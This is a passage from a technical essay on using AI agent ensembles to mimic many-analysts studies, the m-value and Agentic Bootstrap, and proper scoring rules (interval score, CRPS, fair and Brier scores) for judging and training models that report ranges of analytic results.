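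Some of the variation among human analysts was also undesirable because it came from averaging relative changes, which is unreliable when a measure is noisy. For example, a measure that alternates between 1 and 2 has no trend, but its changes alternate between +100% and −50%, which average +25%. Daily sampling makes this worse because daily values are noisier and converting the average to a yearly figure magnifies the error. Huang and colleagues accept that it is an improvement to avoid combining daily sampling with averaged relative changes, even though they define any systematic departure from the human results as an "AI error".

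Low-quality human work does not seem to explain the whole gap. Huang and colleagues picked out the human teams in the top quarter for credentials, reproducible code and peer ratings. These teams' medians were close to those of all the human teams, but only eight teams qualified.

Two other comparisons also found habits shared among agents. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), three data scientists scored how strongly each of the 29 human reports on the soccer data supported a "yes". On these scores, 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' analyses came out as yes. But the agents' scores formed two tight clusters, a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human scores were spread more evenly. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* found that two agents' estimates from the immigration data mostly agreed with the human ones, except when the outcome was a scale combining several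 survey questions. For that outcome, both agents' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction, probably because the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions.

### Agents with opposed beliefs

Giving agents different personas is one way to make them disagree more. Miao and colleagues gave the immigration data to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and assigned 20 agents to each of two personas. One persona favored tougher immigration laws and expected immigration to reduce support for social policies, while the other held the opposite views. Both included an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with access to its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 to report.

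The average estimates under the two personas differed by 0.020, which roughly matched the human gap at 72% of its size. But the gap in Z statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors, was about nine times as large among agents as among people (5.7 versus 0.6).

The 72% figure may also compare numbers in different units. Miao and colleagues interpret both gaps as differences in the probability of supporting a policy, but Mathur and colleagues treated the human estimates as fractions of a standard deviation. The ninefold difference does not have this problem because z statistics have no units.

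The agents' gap was near zero in the first round of their search and grew over the next nine, so a shorter experiment would have reproduced less of the human gap. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real association, the personas' average estimates still differed by 0.008.

Reviewers found most of these analyses acceptable. Across the immigration question and three others, an AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 final reports (86%). Three people with PhD-level training in statistics judged each of 40 sampled reports, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). All the reviewers in this final screen worked from a summary of the methods.

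The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), about as often as two reviewers with those pass rates would agree by chance. Both found most of the analyses defensible, but there is little sign that they objected to the same ones. An AI review may therefore remove different analyses from an ensemble than experts would.

### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues also use agents to judge whether a human result is unusual. They define the m-value, short for multiverse value, as the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would produce a result at least as extreme as the reported one. It is modeled on the p-value, which keeps the analysis fixed and considers new data.

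Write $T(D, A)$ for the statistic, such as Z, that analysis $A$ gives on dataset $D$, and $\Pi$ for a probability distribution over defensible analyses. The m-value of a reported result $t_0$ is

$$m(t_0;\Pi) = 2\min\Big\{\Pr_{A\sim\Pi}\big[T(D,A)\le t_0\big],\ \Pr_{A\sim\Pi}\big[T(D,A)\ge t_0\big]\Big\}$$

The smaller probability is the share of analyses at least as far out in the same tail. Doubling it makes the m-value comparable to a two-sided p-value. For example, one human analysis with a Z of −12.2 had an m-value of 0.03, so about 1.5% of the agents' analyses had a Z that low or lower. If a reported result is a random draw from $\Pi$, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 5% chance of being below 0.05.

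The Agentic Bootstrap estimates $\Pi$ in four steps:

1. A language model writes personas with opposed beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents per persona analyze the data and log every specification they try, including those they would not report. For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000.
3. AI agents check and revise the specifications and reject those with serious errors, which left 4,392.
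4. The organizers count the remaining specifications at or beyond the reported result in each direction, and double the smaller share.

This cost about $100. With $K$ independent specifications, the estimated m-value has a standard error of $\sqrt{m(2-m)/K}$, which is 0.005 for an m-value of 0.05 and all 4,392 specifications. But the specifications are not independent, because each agent built on its own earlier rounds. If each of the 60 agents counted as only one independent specification, the standard error would be 0.04. Miao and colleagues therefore resample whole agent runs to calculate uncertainty.

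The middle 95% of the agents' Z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so some agents found strongly significant negative results and others found significant positive ones. The middle 95% of their effect estimates spanned 0.040, about 2.8 times the average width of a single analysis's confidence interval (0.014). That ratio partly reflects the choice of personas, since two-thirds of the agents started with strong opposing views.

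### Whether extreme human results show selective reporting

Of the human estimates, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, which puts them in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution. Only 1.8% had m-values below 0.01. Miao and colleagues attribute the excess over 5% to selective reporting. The result shows that the human estimates were not random draws from the agents' distribution. But people who reported every analysis they ran would produce the same excess if their methods varied more than the agents' did.

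The difference in variety would not have to be large. Suppose that agents' and people's Z statistics both follow bell curves with the same center, but the human standard deviation is $r$ times as large. The share of human results with an m-value below 0.05 is then

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.96}{r}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. An $r$ of 1.31 gives 13.5% without any selective reporting. In the finance study, the human middle 80% was more than 1.31 times as wide as the agents' on four of the six hypotheses.

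A simple stretch does not explain everything, because it would put 4.9% of the human results below 0.01, rather than the actual 1.8%. The opposed personas may have produced many of the agents' most extreme results, which would leave fewer human results beyond them. The human teams' uncorrected standard errors could also contribute.

Miao and colleagues put more weight on the significant results, where the shares below 0.05 were 40% for people and 16.7% for agents. But almost every result that extreme is significant, so we can estimate how often each group found significance by dividing its share below 0.05 among all results by its share among significant ones. This gives about 34% for people (13.5% / 40%) and about 30% for agents (5% / 16.7%). We would expect a bigger difference if the human teams had reported results mainly because they were significant.

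The small gap between the human camps is further evidence that the teams did not strongly select results to match their beliefs. The agents, which did search for results that fitted their personas, ended up 5.7 apart in Z, while the human camps were 0.6 apart. The human teams could still have favored striking results in either direction, which would not separate the camps.

Miao and colleagues support their interpretation by noting that about 80% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents also used. However, analyses that use the same type of model can still differ in their outcome, sample and controls. Balaji and colleagues point out that Miao and colleagues' agents had instructions to vary their analyses along seven kinds of choice, so the agents may have missed choices outside that list.

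The m-values are similar when a different agent system produces the reference distribution. Using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, Miao and colleagues got m-values with a rank correlation of 0.93 with the originals, and 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 cutoff. But this doesn't show that either distribution is as wide as the human one, because two distributions with the same center will rank human results in much the same order even if both are too narrow. The share of results below the cutoff could also differ considerably between the two systems. About 121 of the 897 results were originally below it and about 63 changed sides, so the share with the second system could be anywhere from 6.5% to 20.5%.

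Further tests could separate selective reporting from a narrow agent distribution:

- **Run the original plans.** The immigration teams submitted plans before running their models. If the planned analyses give results as extreme as the reported ones, the teams did not get those results by choosing among outcomes.
- **Hide the results from analysts.** New analysts could write their code on shuffled data, and the organizers could then run it unchanged on the real data. Selection could not explain any excess that remained.
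- **Record what people discard.** Software could save every model that human analysts fit. Selective reporting would make the reported results more extreme than the discarded ones.
- **Give the agents the missing methods.** If the excess shrinks after agents add methods that only people had used, the agents' distribution was too narrow.

Until someone runs such tests, a small m-value means that a result is unusual among agents' analyses, and the problem could lie with either the result or the agents.

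### Disagreement among models and among investors

Even if agents disagreed too little overall, their disagreement could still help identify hard questions. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, tested a related idea with seven language models from different companies. The models read management's answers to analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls by large US companies and scored them on 13 measures, such as sentiment, political risk and integrity. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was only 0.52.

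If the models disagreed because the companies' statements were ambiguous, investors and financial analysts should also have disagreed more about the companies that divided the models. Boustanifar and Mansouri found no significant link between the models' disagreement and five later outcomes: the spread of analysts' earnings forecasts, the error in those forecasts, the gap between buying and selling prices, trading volume and the variability of returns.

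Some of the disagreement came from errors. One task was to divide the number of specific terms, such as names and dates, by the total number of words. The models' word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than twice it. Replacing those totals with the true count raised the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.47. In other cases, the models interpreted the question differently. Two models cited the same discussion of import tariffs in a call by the retailer Best Buy, but one scored the company's political risk at 0.75 and the other at zero.

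This is only indirect evidence about data analysis, because the models were scoring text and nobody asked people to score the same calls. Investors can also agree about a company's earnings even when its statements leave its integrity unclear. Boustanifar and Mansouri averaged the models' disagreement over all 13 measures, which could hide a link for any one of them. Still, their result means disagreement among models needs checking against human disagreement before anyone treats it as a sign of a hard question.

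### What agent ensembles can be used for

The best-supported use of AI agents' spread is to identify the choices where human analysts might differ. In the immigration data, the sign of the agents' results depended heavily on whether they measured immigration as a stock or a flow, one of the five choices that Borjas and Breznau linked to the gap between camps of human analysts. But a list of choices drawn only from agents will be incomplete. None of the 158 finance runs used an outlier rule for market efficiency, although a third of the human teams did, so organizers should add options from published papers and from people who know the field.

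An ensemble's spread can also serve as a provisional lower bound on human spread if the agents have neutral instructions and someone has checked their code. In the finance study, this would have worked for the middle 80% on five of the six hypotheses, though less well for the middle half. A coding error probably caused the one exception for the middle 80%. The spread of an ensemble with opposed personas is not a lower bound, because the organizers can widen it by choosing stronger personas or longer searches.

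The evidence does not support using agents as a stand-in for experts. Multiplying the agents' spread by a constant would not fix the mismatch, because in the finance study the width of the middle 80% of human results ranged from about one-fiftieth of the agents' width to more than 20 times it. The mismatch may also grow as models improve, since the agents' spread could narrow with each generation while experts disagree as much as before. GPT-5.2 always used the same trend model where its predecessors had varied, and Boustanifar and Mansouri found that newer models differed less from each other. Anyone who wants agents to represent experts should collect human analyses for a sample of the same datasets and check how many of the results fall inside the agents' range.

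## Scoring a reported range against a set of analyses

Counting how many analysts' results fall inside a range is a useful check but a poor way to score the range. If a model outputs −1,000 to 1,000 for every effect, its ranges will contain nearly every estimate but be uninformative. Requiring exactly 80% coverage doesn't solve this, because the model could output that range for four questions out of five and a single absurd value for the fifth.

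Penalizing width as well can still go wrong. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) simulated a series whose next value is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and compared three ways of making 95% intervals over 100,000 forecasts. The last column gives the interval score, explained below, where lower is better.

| How the forecaster sets the interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
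|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution of the next value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| The narrowest average width that keeps 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest method scores best when judged on coverage and average width. But its average width is low because its range shrinks to a single point when the next value is most uncertain, which is when a reader most needs a range.

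### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a report and a result into one number. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed these rules in the 1970s into a principled way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. Gneiting and Raftery define scores as rewards, but the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

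Scoring rules that look sensible can fail this test badly. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure, each based on five runs of a weather model. The errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the five runs implied, so a good score should favor widening the forecasts. One proper score was best when they multiplied the spread by 1.62, but an improper score, the forecast's probability density at the observed value, was best when they multiplied it by 0.05.

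Analysts also tend to be overconfident. *Nonstandard Errors* reports that participants in the finance study underestimated how much results would vary across teams. A score for reported ranges therefore has to penalize ranges that are too narrow without letting analysts score well just by reporting very wide ones.

### The interval score

The interval score is a proper rule for a range with a stated coverage. For a central range from $l$ to $u$ with coverage $1-\alpha$, and a result $x$, it is

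$$S_\alpha(l,u;x) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-x) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,x-u)$$

The forecaster's score, where lower is better, is the width of the range plus a penalty if the result falls outside it. For an 80% range, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the penalty is ten times the distance from the result to the nearer end of the range.

Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the range they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end by a small amount $d$. The extra width adds $d$ to the score, but the penalty falls by $10d$ for every result above the range. Raising the end therefore improves the average score as long as more than 10% of results lie above the range. The same argument applies to the lower end, so the best 80% range leaves out 10% of the results on each side. For the 29 soccer estimates, that range is 1.02 to 1.71.

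### The target decides which report wins

Suppose five analyses of one dataset give effects of 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.26. One model gives an 80% range of 0.18 to 0.34 (report A), and another gives 0.05 to 0.60 (report B). The table shows the interval score for each report.

| Result to score against | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 + 10 × 0.13 = 1.46 | 0.55 |
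| 0.15 | 0.16 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 + 10 × 0.26 = 2.76 | 0.55 |
| **Average over the five analyses** | **1.00** | **0.55** |
| **Pooled mean, 0.26** | **0.16** | **0.55** |

Report B scores better against the five analyses, and report A scores better against the pooled mean. Both comparisons use the same proper score, so requiring a proper score doesn't determine which target to use. It only ensures that the forecaster does best by reporting its honest belief about the target the evaluator has chosen.

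If the target is the pooled mean, the reported range expresses uncertainty about a single number. The analysts all use the same data, so a model that could run enough analyses could estimate their mean almost exactly, and its best range would have almost no width however much the analysts disagreed. Uncertainty about which analysts will take part would widen the range only a little, because the mean of 100 independent analyses has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single analysis.

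Someone who favors pooling could instead score the reported range against the whole pooled interval, treated as a distribution. The best-scoring range would then reflect sampling error but almost none of the between-analyst heterogeneity $\tau$, so this target suits only users who want the average result.

### The continuous ranked probability score

An 80% range doesn't show where the results are likely to fall within it. If the model reports a full distribution, the evaluator can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Write $F(y)$ for the probability that the report gives to a result of $y$ or less. The score for a result $x$ is

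$$\text{CRPS}(F,x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(y)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le y\}\big)^2\,dy = \operatorname{E}|X-x| - \tfrac12\operatorname{E}|X-X'|$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x\le y\}$ is 1 if $x$ is at most $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the reported distribution. The score is in the same units as the effect, and for a report that names a single value it is just the absolute error.

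The term $\operatorname{E}|X-x|$ is the average distance between a draw from the reported distribution and the result. On its own it would be an improper score, because a forecaster would do best by reporting a single point. Against the five analyses, a report that gives each of the five values a probability of one-fifth has an average distance of 0.20, while a report of their median alone has 0.14. Subtracting half the average distance between two draws from the report lowers the first figure to 0.10 and leaves the second at 0.14, so the report that matches the distribution of the analyses gets the lower, better score.

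The same thing happens with any ensemble. Let $G(y)$ be the share of the $m$ analyses with an estimate of $y$ or less. Expanding the square in the CRPS and averaging over the analyses gives

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{CRPS}(F,x_i) = \int\big(F^2-2FG+G\big)\,dy = \int (F-G)^2\,dy + \int G(1-G)\,dy$$

The last integral does not depend on the report, so only the squared difference between $F$ and $G$ matters. It is smallest when $F$ equals $G$, so the best report is the ensemble's own distribution. Without access to the ensemble, a model's best report is the average of the possible distributions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

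To put reports A and B on this scale, we treat each as a bell curve with the stated 80% range. The next table also includes the mean reported as a single point and the five estimates with a probability of one-fifth each.

| Report | CRPS, average over five analyses | CRPS, pooled mean |
|---|---|---|
| A as a bell curve | 0.123 | 0.015 |
| B as a bell curve | 0.116 | 0.058 |
| 0.26 only | 0.152 | 0 |
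| The five estimates | 0.100 | 0.052 |

Under the CRPS, whether A or B scores better again depends on the target. When the target is the five analyses, B's lead is much smaller than under the interval score, which puts more weight on the ends of the range. The interval score, perhaps computed at several coverage levels, is therefore better for an evaluator who cares most about extreme results, while the CRPS is better for judging the whole shape of a distribution.

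When results form clusters, the shape of the reported distribution affects its score. Gao and Xiao's agents put annual growth in trading volume near 6.1% when they measured it in dollars (90 agents) and near −4.6% when they measured it in shares (60 agents). The best 80% range runs from −4.6 to 6.1, although no agent found anything near zero. A report that puts 60% of its probability at 6.1 and 40% at −4.6 has a better average CRPS (about 2.57) than one that spreads its probability evenly between them (3.57). Reporting the two estimands separately would be better still.

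Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, uses the forecast's probability density at the result. It is less suitable here because many agents may get exactly the same estimate. Gneiting and Raftery describe how forecasters can exploit this score when results can take only certain values, by placing tall, narrow spikes of density on those values.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

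The integral of $(F-G)^2$ is a divergence, meaning that it measures how far apart two distributions are and equals zero when they match. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) recommends it for comparing simulated temperatures with observed ones. For a given set of analyses, the divergence and the average CRPS rank reports in the same order, because they differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the report.

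Other popular divergences can favor overconfidence. One is the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between two cumulative distributions. Suppose analyses are equally likely to give any value between 0 and 1, and the evaluator collects just one. An honest report of that uniform distribution has an expected distance of 1/3 from the result, but a report of 0.5 with certainty has a better score of 1/4. Squaring the difference between the cumulative distributions before integrating corrects this, because the honest report then scores 1/6 and the overconfident one still scores 1/4.

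The problem shrinks slowly as the ensemble grows. In simulations by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, overconfident reports scored better than the honest one under the Wasserstein distance with up to 25 observations. Many ensembles are no larger than that. The reanalysis of 100 published claims, for example, collected about five analyses of each.

### When the ensemble is small

The analyses that an evaluator has collected are only a sample of those that similar analysts could have produced. Write $\hat G$ for the distribution of the $m$ collected estimates and $G$ for the distribution they came from. At any value $y$, $\hat G(y)$ is a share based on $m$ independent analyses, so its variance is $G(1-G)/m$. The expected divergence is therefore

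$$\operatorname{E}\int (F-\hat G)^2\,dy = \int (F-G)^2\,dy + \frac1m\int G(1-G)\,dy$$

The added term is the same for every report on a given question, so it doesn't change which report is expected to do best. But it distorts comparisons across questions. If $\int G(1-G)\,dy$ is 0.10, a perfect report has an expected divergence of 0.02 with five analyses and less than 0.001 with 150. A model could look worse on one set of questions only because fewer people had analyzed them.

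The average CRPS has a related problem. Even a perfect report scores worse where analysts disagree more, because the expected score includes the whole of $\int G(1-G)\,dy$, however many analyses there are. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores for competing forecasts are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same cases.

For comparisons across questions, the evaluator can subtract an estimate of the added term from the divergence:

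$$\int (F-\hat G)^2\,dy - \frac{1}{m-1}\int \hat G(1-\hat G)\,dy$$

The divisor is $m-1$ because a small sample tends to understate the spread. This corrected score can be negative on a single question, but its average over many questions estimates the true divergence without bias.

With the five analyses in the example, the correction is 0.100/4 = 0.025. The uncorrected divergences are 0.023 for report A and 0.016 for report B, both below the divergence expected from a perfect report. Five analyses are therefore too few to show that either bell curve is wrong, and it would take many such questions to tell a model that reports like A from one that reports like B.

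B has the best possible interval score on these five analyses, but that doesn't make it the ideal 80% range. The range from the lowest to the highest of five independent results contains, on average, only two-thirds of the distribution they came from, so a model that learned to match such ranges exactly would be overconfident. A model that minimizes its expected score over many questions avoids this because it has to produce its range without access to the five results.

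Thorarinsdottir and colleagues compared 15 climate models with two reconstructions of past temperatures. Three of the models differed from the reconstructions about as much as the reconstructions differed from each other, which the researchers considered the best performance one could reasonably hope for. An evaluator with a large set of analyses could create a similar benchmark by splitting the set at random and measuring the divergence between the halves. If a model's reports diverge from each half by about that much, the model is doing as well as a second group of analysts.

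### When the report is also a sample

A model might produce its report by running $M$ analyses of its own and submitting their results as its distribution. The CRPS then contains another effect of small numbers, and this one does change the ranking. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, showed that using $M$ runs instead of an unlimited number adds

$$\frac{\operatorname{E}|X_1-X_2|}{2M}$$

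to the expected score, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the results of two different runs. This penalty grows with the disagreement among the runs, so a model can reduce it by making its runs more alike.

Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calculated how strong this incentive is when the runs and the results both follow bell curves with the same center. If the results have a standard deviation of 1 and the runs have a standard deviation of $a$, the ordinary CRPS is best when

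$$\frac{a^2}{1+a^2} = \frac12\left(1-\frac1M\right)^2$$

With two runs, the best $a$ is 0.38. It rises to 0.63 with four runs and 0.79 with eight, and approaches 1 as the number of runs grows.

Ferro's solution is a fair score, which is best on average when the runs come from the same distribution as the results. For the CRPS, this means averaging the distances between different runs only, without counting each run's zero distance from itself. Applying the same correction to the target gives

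$$\frac{1}{Mm}\sum_{i,j}|X_i-x_j| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i\ne k}|X_i-X_k| \;-\; \frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{j\ne l}|x_j-x_l|$$

where $X_i$ are the model's runs and $x_j$ are the analyses it is trying to predict. The expected value is exactly $\int(F-G)^2\,dy$ for any $M$ and $m$ of at least two. With a single run, no useful fair score exists, because one result carries no information about spread.

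Evaluators don't always need a fair score. *Ensemble forecasts*, a guide to the scoringrules software package, points out that people who make decisions from a forecast usually have only the submitted values, not the distribution behind them. If a user will see only the model's eight results, the ordinary CRPS measures how well those results serve that user. A fair score is appropriate for judging the process that generated them. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) likewise recommends a correction for comparing systems that submit different numbers of forecasts.

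Fair scores also assume that the runs are independent. Ferro shows that if they aren't, the evaluator has to know the form of the dependence, and for some forms no useful fair score exists. Estimating the dependence from the same runs doesn't work. Miao and colleagues' agents built on their own earlier results, so their runs would not be independent. Picking one result at random from each separate agent would largely avoid the problem.

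### Near-duplicates and weights

Copies of an analysis can change the best report without adding any information. If someone adds ten copies of the analysis that gave 0.20, 11 of the 15 results are 0.20. The best 80% range shrinks from 0.05–0.60 to 0.15–0.30, because the lowest and highest results now each make up less than 10% of the ensemble.

An evaluator can prevent this by giving each analysis a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to one. The derivation for the CRPS still holds, with $G(y)$ now the total weight of the estimates at or below $y$. If the 11 copies share a weight of one-fifth, the best range is 0.05–0.60 again. The choice of weights determines what the best report predicts:

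| Weighting | What the best report predicts |
|---|---|
| Every estimate counts equally | An estimate picked at random from the collection |
| Every analyst counts equally | The result of an analyst picked at random |
| Every language model counts equally | A run of a model picked at random |
| Every option at a fork counts equally | A specification picked by chance at each fork |

Weighting by analyst is the natural choice for a range meant to show what another analyst would find. If several analysts independently choose the same method, each result should count, because their agreement shows that the method is popular. Agreement among ten runs of one language model is weaker evidence of popularity, because it mostly reflects that model's tendencies. Weighting by fork makes sense for someone who thinks popularity is no guide to which defensible option is right.

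Thorarinsdottir and colleagues point out that the average CRPS remains proper for correlated analyses if their results all have the same distribution, so honest reporting is still the best strategy. But correlated analyses provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For independent analyses with unequal weights, the $1/m$ in the expected divergence becomes $\sum_i w_i^2$. If near-copies share one weight, the evaluator should count them as a single analysis in this sum.

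### Invalid analyses and extreme estimates

Lefort-Besnard and colleagues note that multiverse analysis assumes every pipeline is correct. Scoring against a set of analyses has the same weakness, because a model gets credit for predicting coding errors too.

Excluding one analysis can change the comparison substantially. If the analysis that gave 0.60 is excluded because of a coding error, the average interval score over the remaining four is 0.56 for report A and 0.55 for report B, so B's large lead almost disappears. The best range becomes 0.05 to 0.30. Evaluators should therefore decide on exclusions before they see any model's report. Where reviewers disagree about an analysis, they can reduce its weight instead of fully including or excluding it.

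One undetected mistake can dominate an average of raw scores over many questions. One of the 164 finance teams reported an estimate of 74,491%, which adds about 74,491/164 ≈ 454 points to the average CRPS of any reasonable report. It adds almost the same amount for every report, so it hardly affects the ranking on this question, but it would outweigh the scores on most other questions. The same estimate adds only about 74,491/164² ≈ 2.8 points to the divergence, because its 1/164 share is squared. An evaluator who expects undetected errors should therefore average divergences across questions instead of raw scores.

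### Effects on different scales

All of these scores require estimates on one scale. If teams use different measures, as the groups that studied marital status did, the organizers have to convert the results first. Breznau and colleagues, for example, converted the immigration teams' results to average marginal effects, meaning the average change in support for a policy when immigration rises by one unit. If no conversion is possible, each group of comparable results needs its own range and score.

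The scale also affects the penalty for a miss. An odds ratio of 0.5 misses a range with a lower limit of 1 by 0.5, and an odds ratio of 2 misses a range with an upper limit of 1 by 1.0, although one result halves the odds and the other doubles them. On the log scale, both misses are 0.69. The best report describes the same distribution on either scale, but the scale can change which of two imperfect reports scores better, so the evaluator should choose it in advance. For ratios, the log scale is usually better.

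Scores from different questions need a common scale before they can be averaged, because one dataset may measure income in dollars and another may measure pain on a ten-point scale. Dividing each score by the spread of the analyses makes the rule improper. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to analysts agreeing closely and to their scattering ten times as widely. Dividing by their actual spread gives the case of close agreement ten times the weight, so the model would score better on average by reporting a narrower range than its probabilities imply. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's score using a reference forecast, are generally improper. It is safer to divide by a quantity fixed before anyone analyzes the data, such as the standard deviation of the outcome.

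### Scoring the share of analyses that support a claim

Some analysts report only a verdict, and some readers mainly want to know how many analysts would support a claim. For this, the evaluator can use the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, with support counted as 1 and anything else as 0. If a share $s$ of the analyses supports the claim and the model reports a probability $p$, the average score is

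$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (p-v_i)^2 = (p-s)^2 + s(1-s)$$

where $v_i$ is the verdict of analysis $i$. This has the same form as the result for the CRPS, which is in fact the Brier score for "the estimate is at most $y$" added up over every value of $y$. The best report is the share $s$.

In the immigration study, 23 of the 89 conclusions (25.8%) supported the hypothesis. A model that reports 25.8% as the probability of support gets an average Brier score of 0.19 across the conclusions, while a model that reports 0% gets 0.26. If the evaluator scored against the majority verdict instead, the model that reports 0% would get a perfect score of 0 and the one that reports 25.8% would get 0.07. Scoring against a majority verdict, like scoring against a pooled mean, therefore doesn't reward a model for reporting disagreement.

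The score also depends on how the evaluator treats the 12 of 89 conclusions that the data could not test the hypothesis. The evaluator can leave them out, which raises the share in support from 25.8% to 29.9%. Or the model can give separate probabilities for "supported", "rejected" and "not testable", and the evaluator can add up the squared differences from the actual shares of 25.8%, 60.7% and 13.5%. A model that gave no probability to "not testable" but got the ratio of the other two right would then have a divergence of 0.029.

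Comparing Brier scores across claims again requires care. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes 38 analyses of brain activity measured with light. About 81% of the teams supported one hypothesis and 58% supported another. A perfect report has an average Brier score of 0.15 on the first and 0.24 on the second, so a model that reported 70% on the first, 11 percentage points too low, would still score better than a perfect report on the second. Subtracting $s(1-s)$ from each score removes most of this difference. With 38 verdicts, the remaining effect of the small sample is less than 0.01.

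If the model estimates the share from a few runs of its own, the ordinary Brier score again favors overconfidence. In Ferro's example, the true share is 25%, but the score is best when each run supports the claim 0% of the time with two runs, 17% with four, and 21% with eight. The fair version subtracts $i(M-i)/\big(M^2(M-1)\big)$, where $i$ of the $M$ runs support the claim, and is best when each run supports it 25% of the time.

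A share of verdicts is still a poor substitute for a range of effects when both are available. In the immigration study, the verdicts were divided even though nearly all the estimates were close to zero. An evaluator can reduce that disagreement by using one rule to turn all the estimates into verdicts, but a model could still predict the share correctly and get the size of the effect wrong.

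## Training models to report the range

A score for reported ranges can also serve as a reward, so a trainer could use it to teach a language model what independent analysts are likely to find. The procedure would have five steps:

1. The trainer picks a dataset and states the question and the estimand.
2. The model examines the data and reports a distribution for the results of defensible analyses, for example as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.
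3. Independent agents analyze the same data without seeing the report, and reviewers remove invalid analyses.
4. A program scores the report against the remaining estimates.
5. The score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn high rewards.

The model answers each question many times during training, but the trainer needs to run each ensemble only once and can store the results. At Gao and Xiao's prices, 30 analyses cost between $126 and $174, so 1,000 questions would cost up to $174,000. The trainer also has to limit how many analyses the model runs before it reports. Without a limit, the model could build a full ensemble of its own for every question, and the training would save nothing.

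Reinforcement learning methods often compare several answers to the same question and reward those that score above the group's average. This suits the task because the part of the score that depends only on how much the analysts disagree is the same for every report, so it cancels out. Some methods also divide by the spread of scores within the group. Trainers should skip this step because it can distort the incentive in much the same way as dividing by the spread of the analyses.

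With a fixed budget, the trainer must choose between more questions and more analyses of each. A proper score favors the honest report on average even if each question has only one analysis, which is a reason to prefer more questions. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model against a single outcome can teach it to rationalize that outcome. A few analyses per question would reduce this risk.

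### What each position would change

The three positions on many-analysts studies lead to different training targets, so models trained on them give different reports. The table applies each position to the soccer data.

| Position | What the trainer does with the ensemble | What a well-trained model would report |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the estimates | Combines them into one value | An odds ratio close to 1.24, with almost no range |
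| Report the spread | Keeps all 29 estimates | An 80% range of 1.02 to 1.71 |
| Separate errors and different questions | Keeps valid analyses of one stated question | An 80% range of roughly 1.20 to 1.46 |

The last range is a rough estimate based on the ten teams that definitely asked about discrimination, assuming their results follow a bell curve.

Some researchers who work on multiverse methods support filtering. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) recommends using a small set of scientifically plausible models rather than every possible combination of covariates. As with human analyses, the filter should not depend on the estimates. In a multiverse analysis of research on political parties, *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) sorts estimates by how often the underlying machine-learning step failed and judges some of them untrustworthy.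 A trainer could apply a similar rule without looking at the estimates.

### What calibration training has achieved

No published study appears to have trained a model to report the range of estimates that different analytic choices produce and scored that range against an ensemble of analyses. The argument that this would work is therefore an inference from experiments on parts of the method.

One ability a model needs to report a range is producing a distribution. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. Before training, the models' answers often clustered on a few values. The researchers tried two kinds of fine-tuning. In one, they trained the model to match the calculated probability of each next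 piece of text. In the other, they drew numbers from the distribution and trained the model on them as if they were correct answers.

They trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others, drawing 1,000 numbers for each test prompt. Both methods reduced the distance between the model's numbers and the right distribution by a median factor of two to four. One of the test families had four separate peaks, while no training family had more than one peak inside its range. This matters because estimates from many analyses of one dataset can also form clusters.

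The training also had side effects. Scores on a set of general ability tests fell for eight of the 12 models under both methods, with the largest drops in arithmetic. One of the methods made seven models less likely to produce correctly formatted multiple-choice questions. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may be part of the cause. A model that reports better ranges but does worse arithmetic would be a poor data analyst, so a trainer should test the model's ordinary analyses before and after training.

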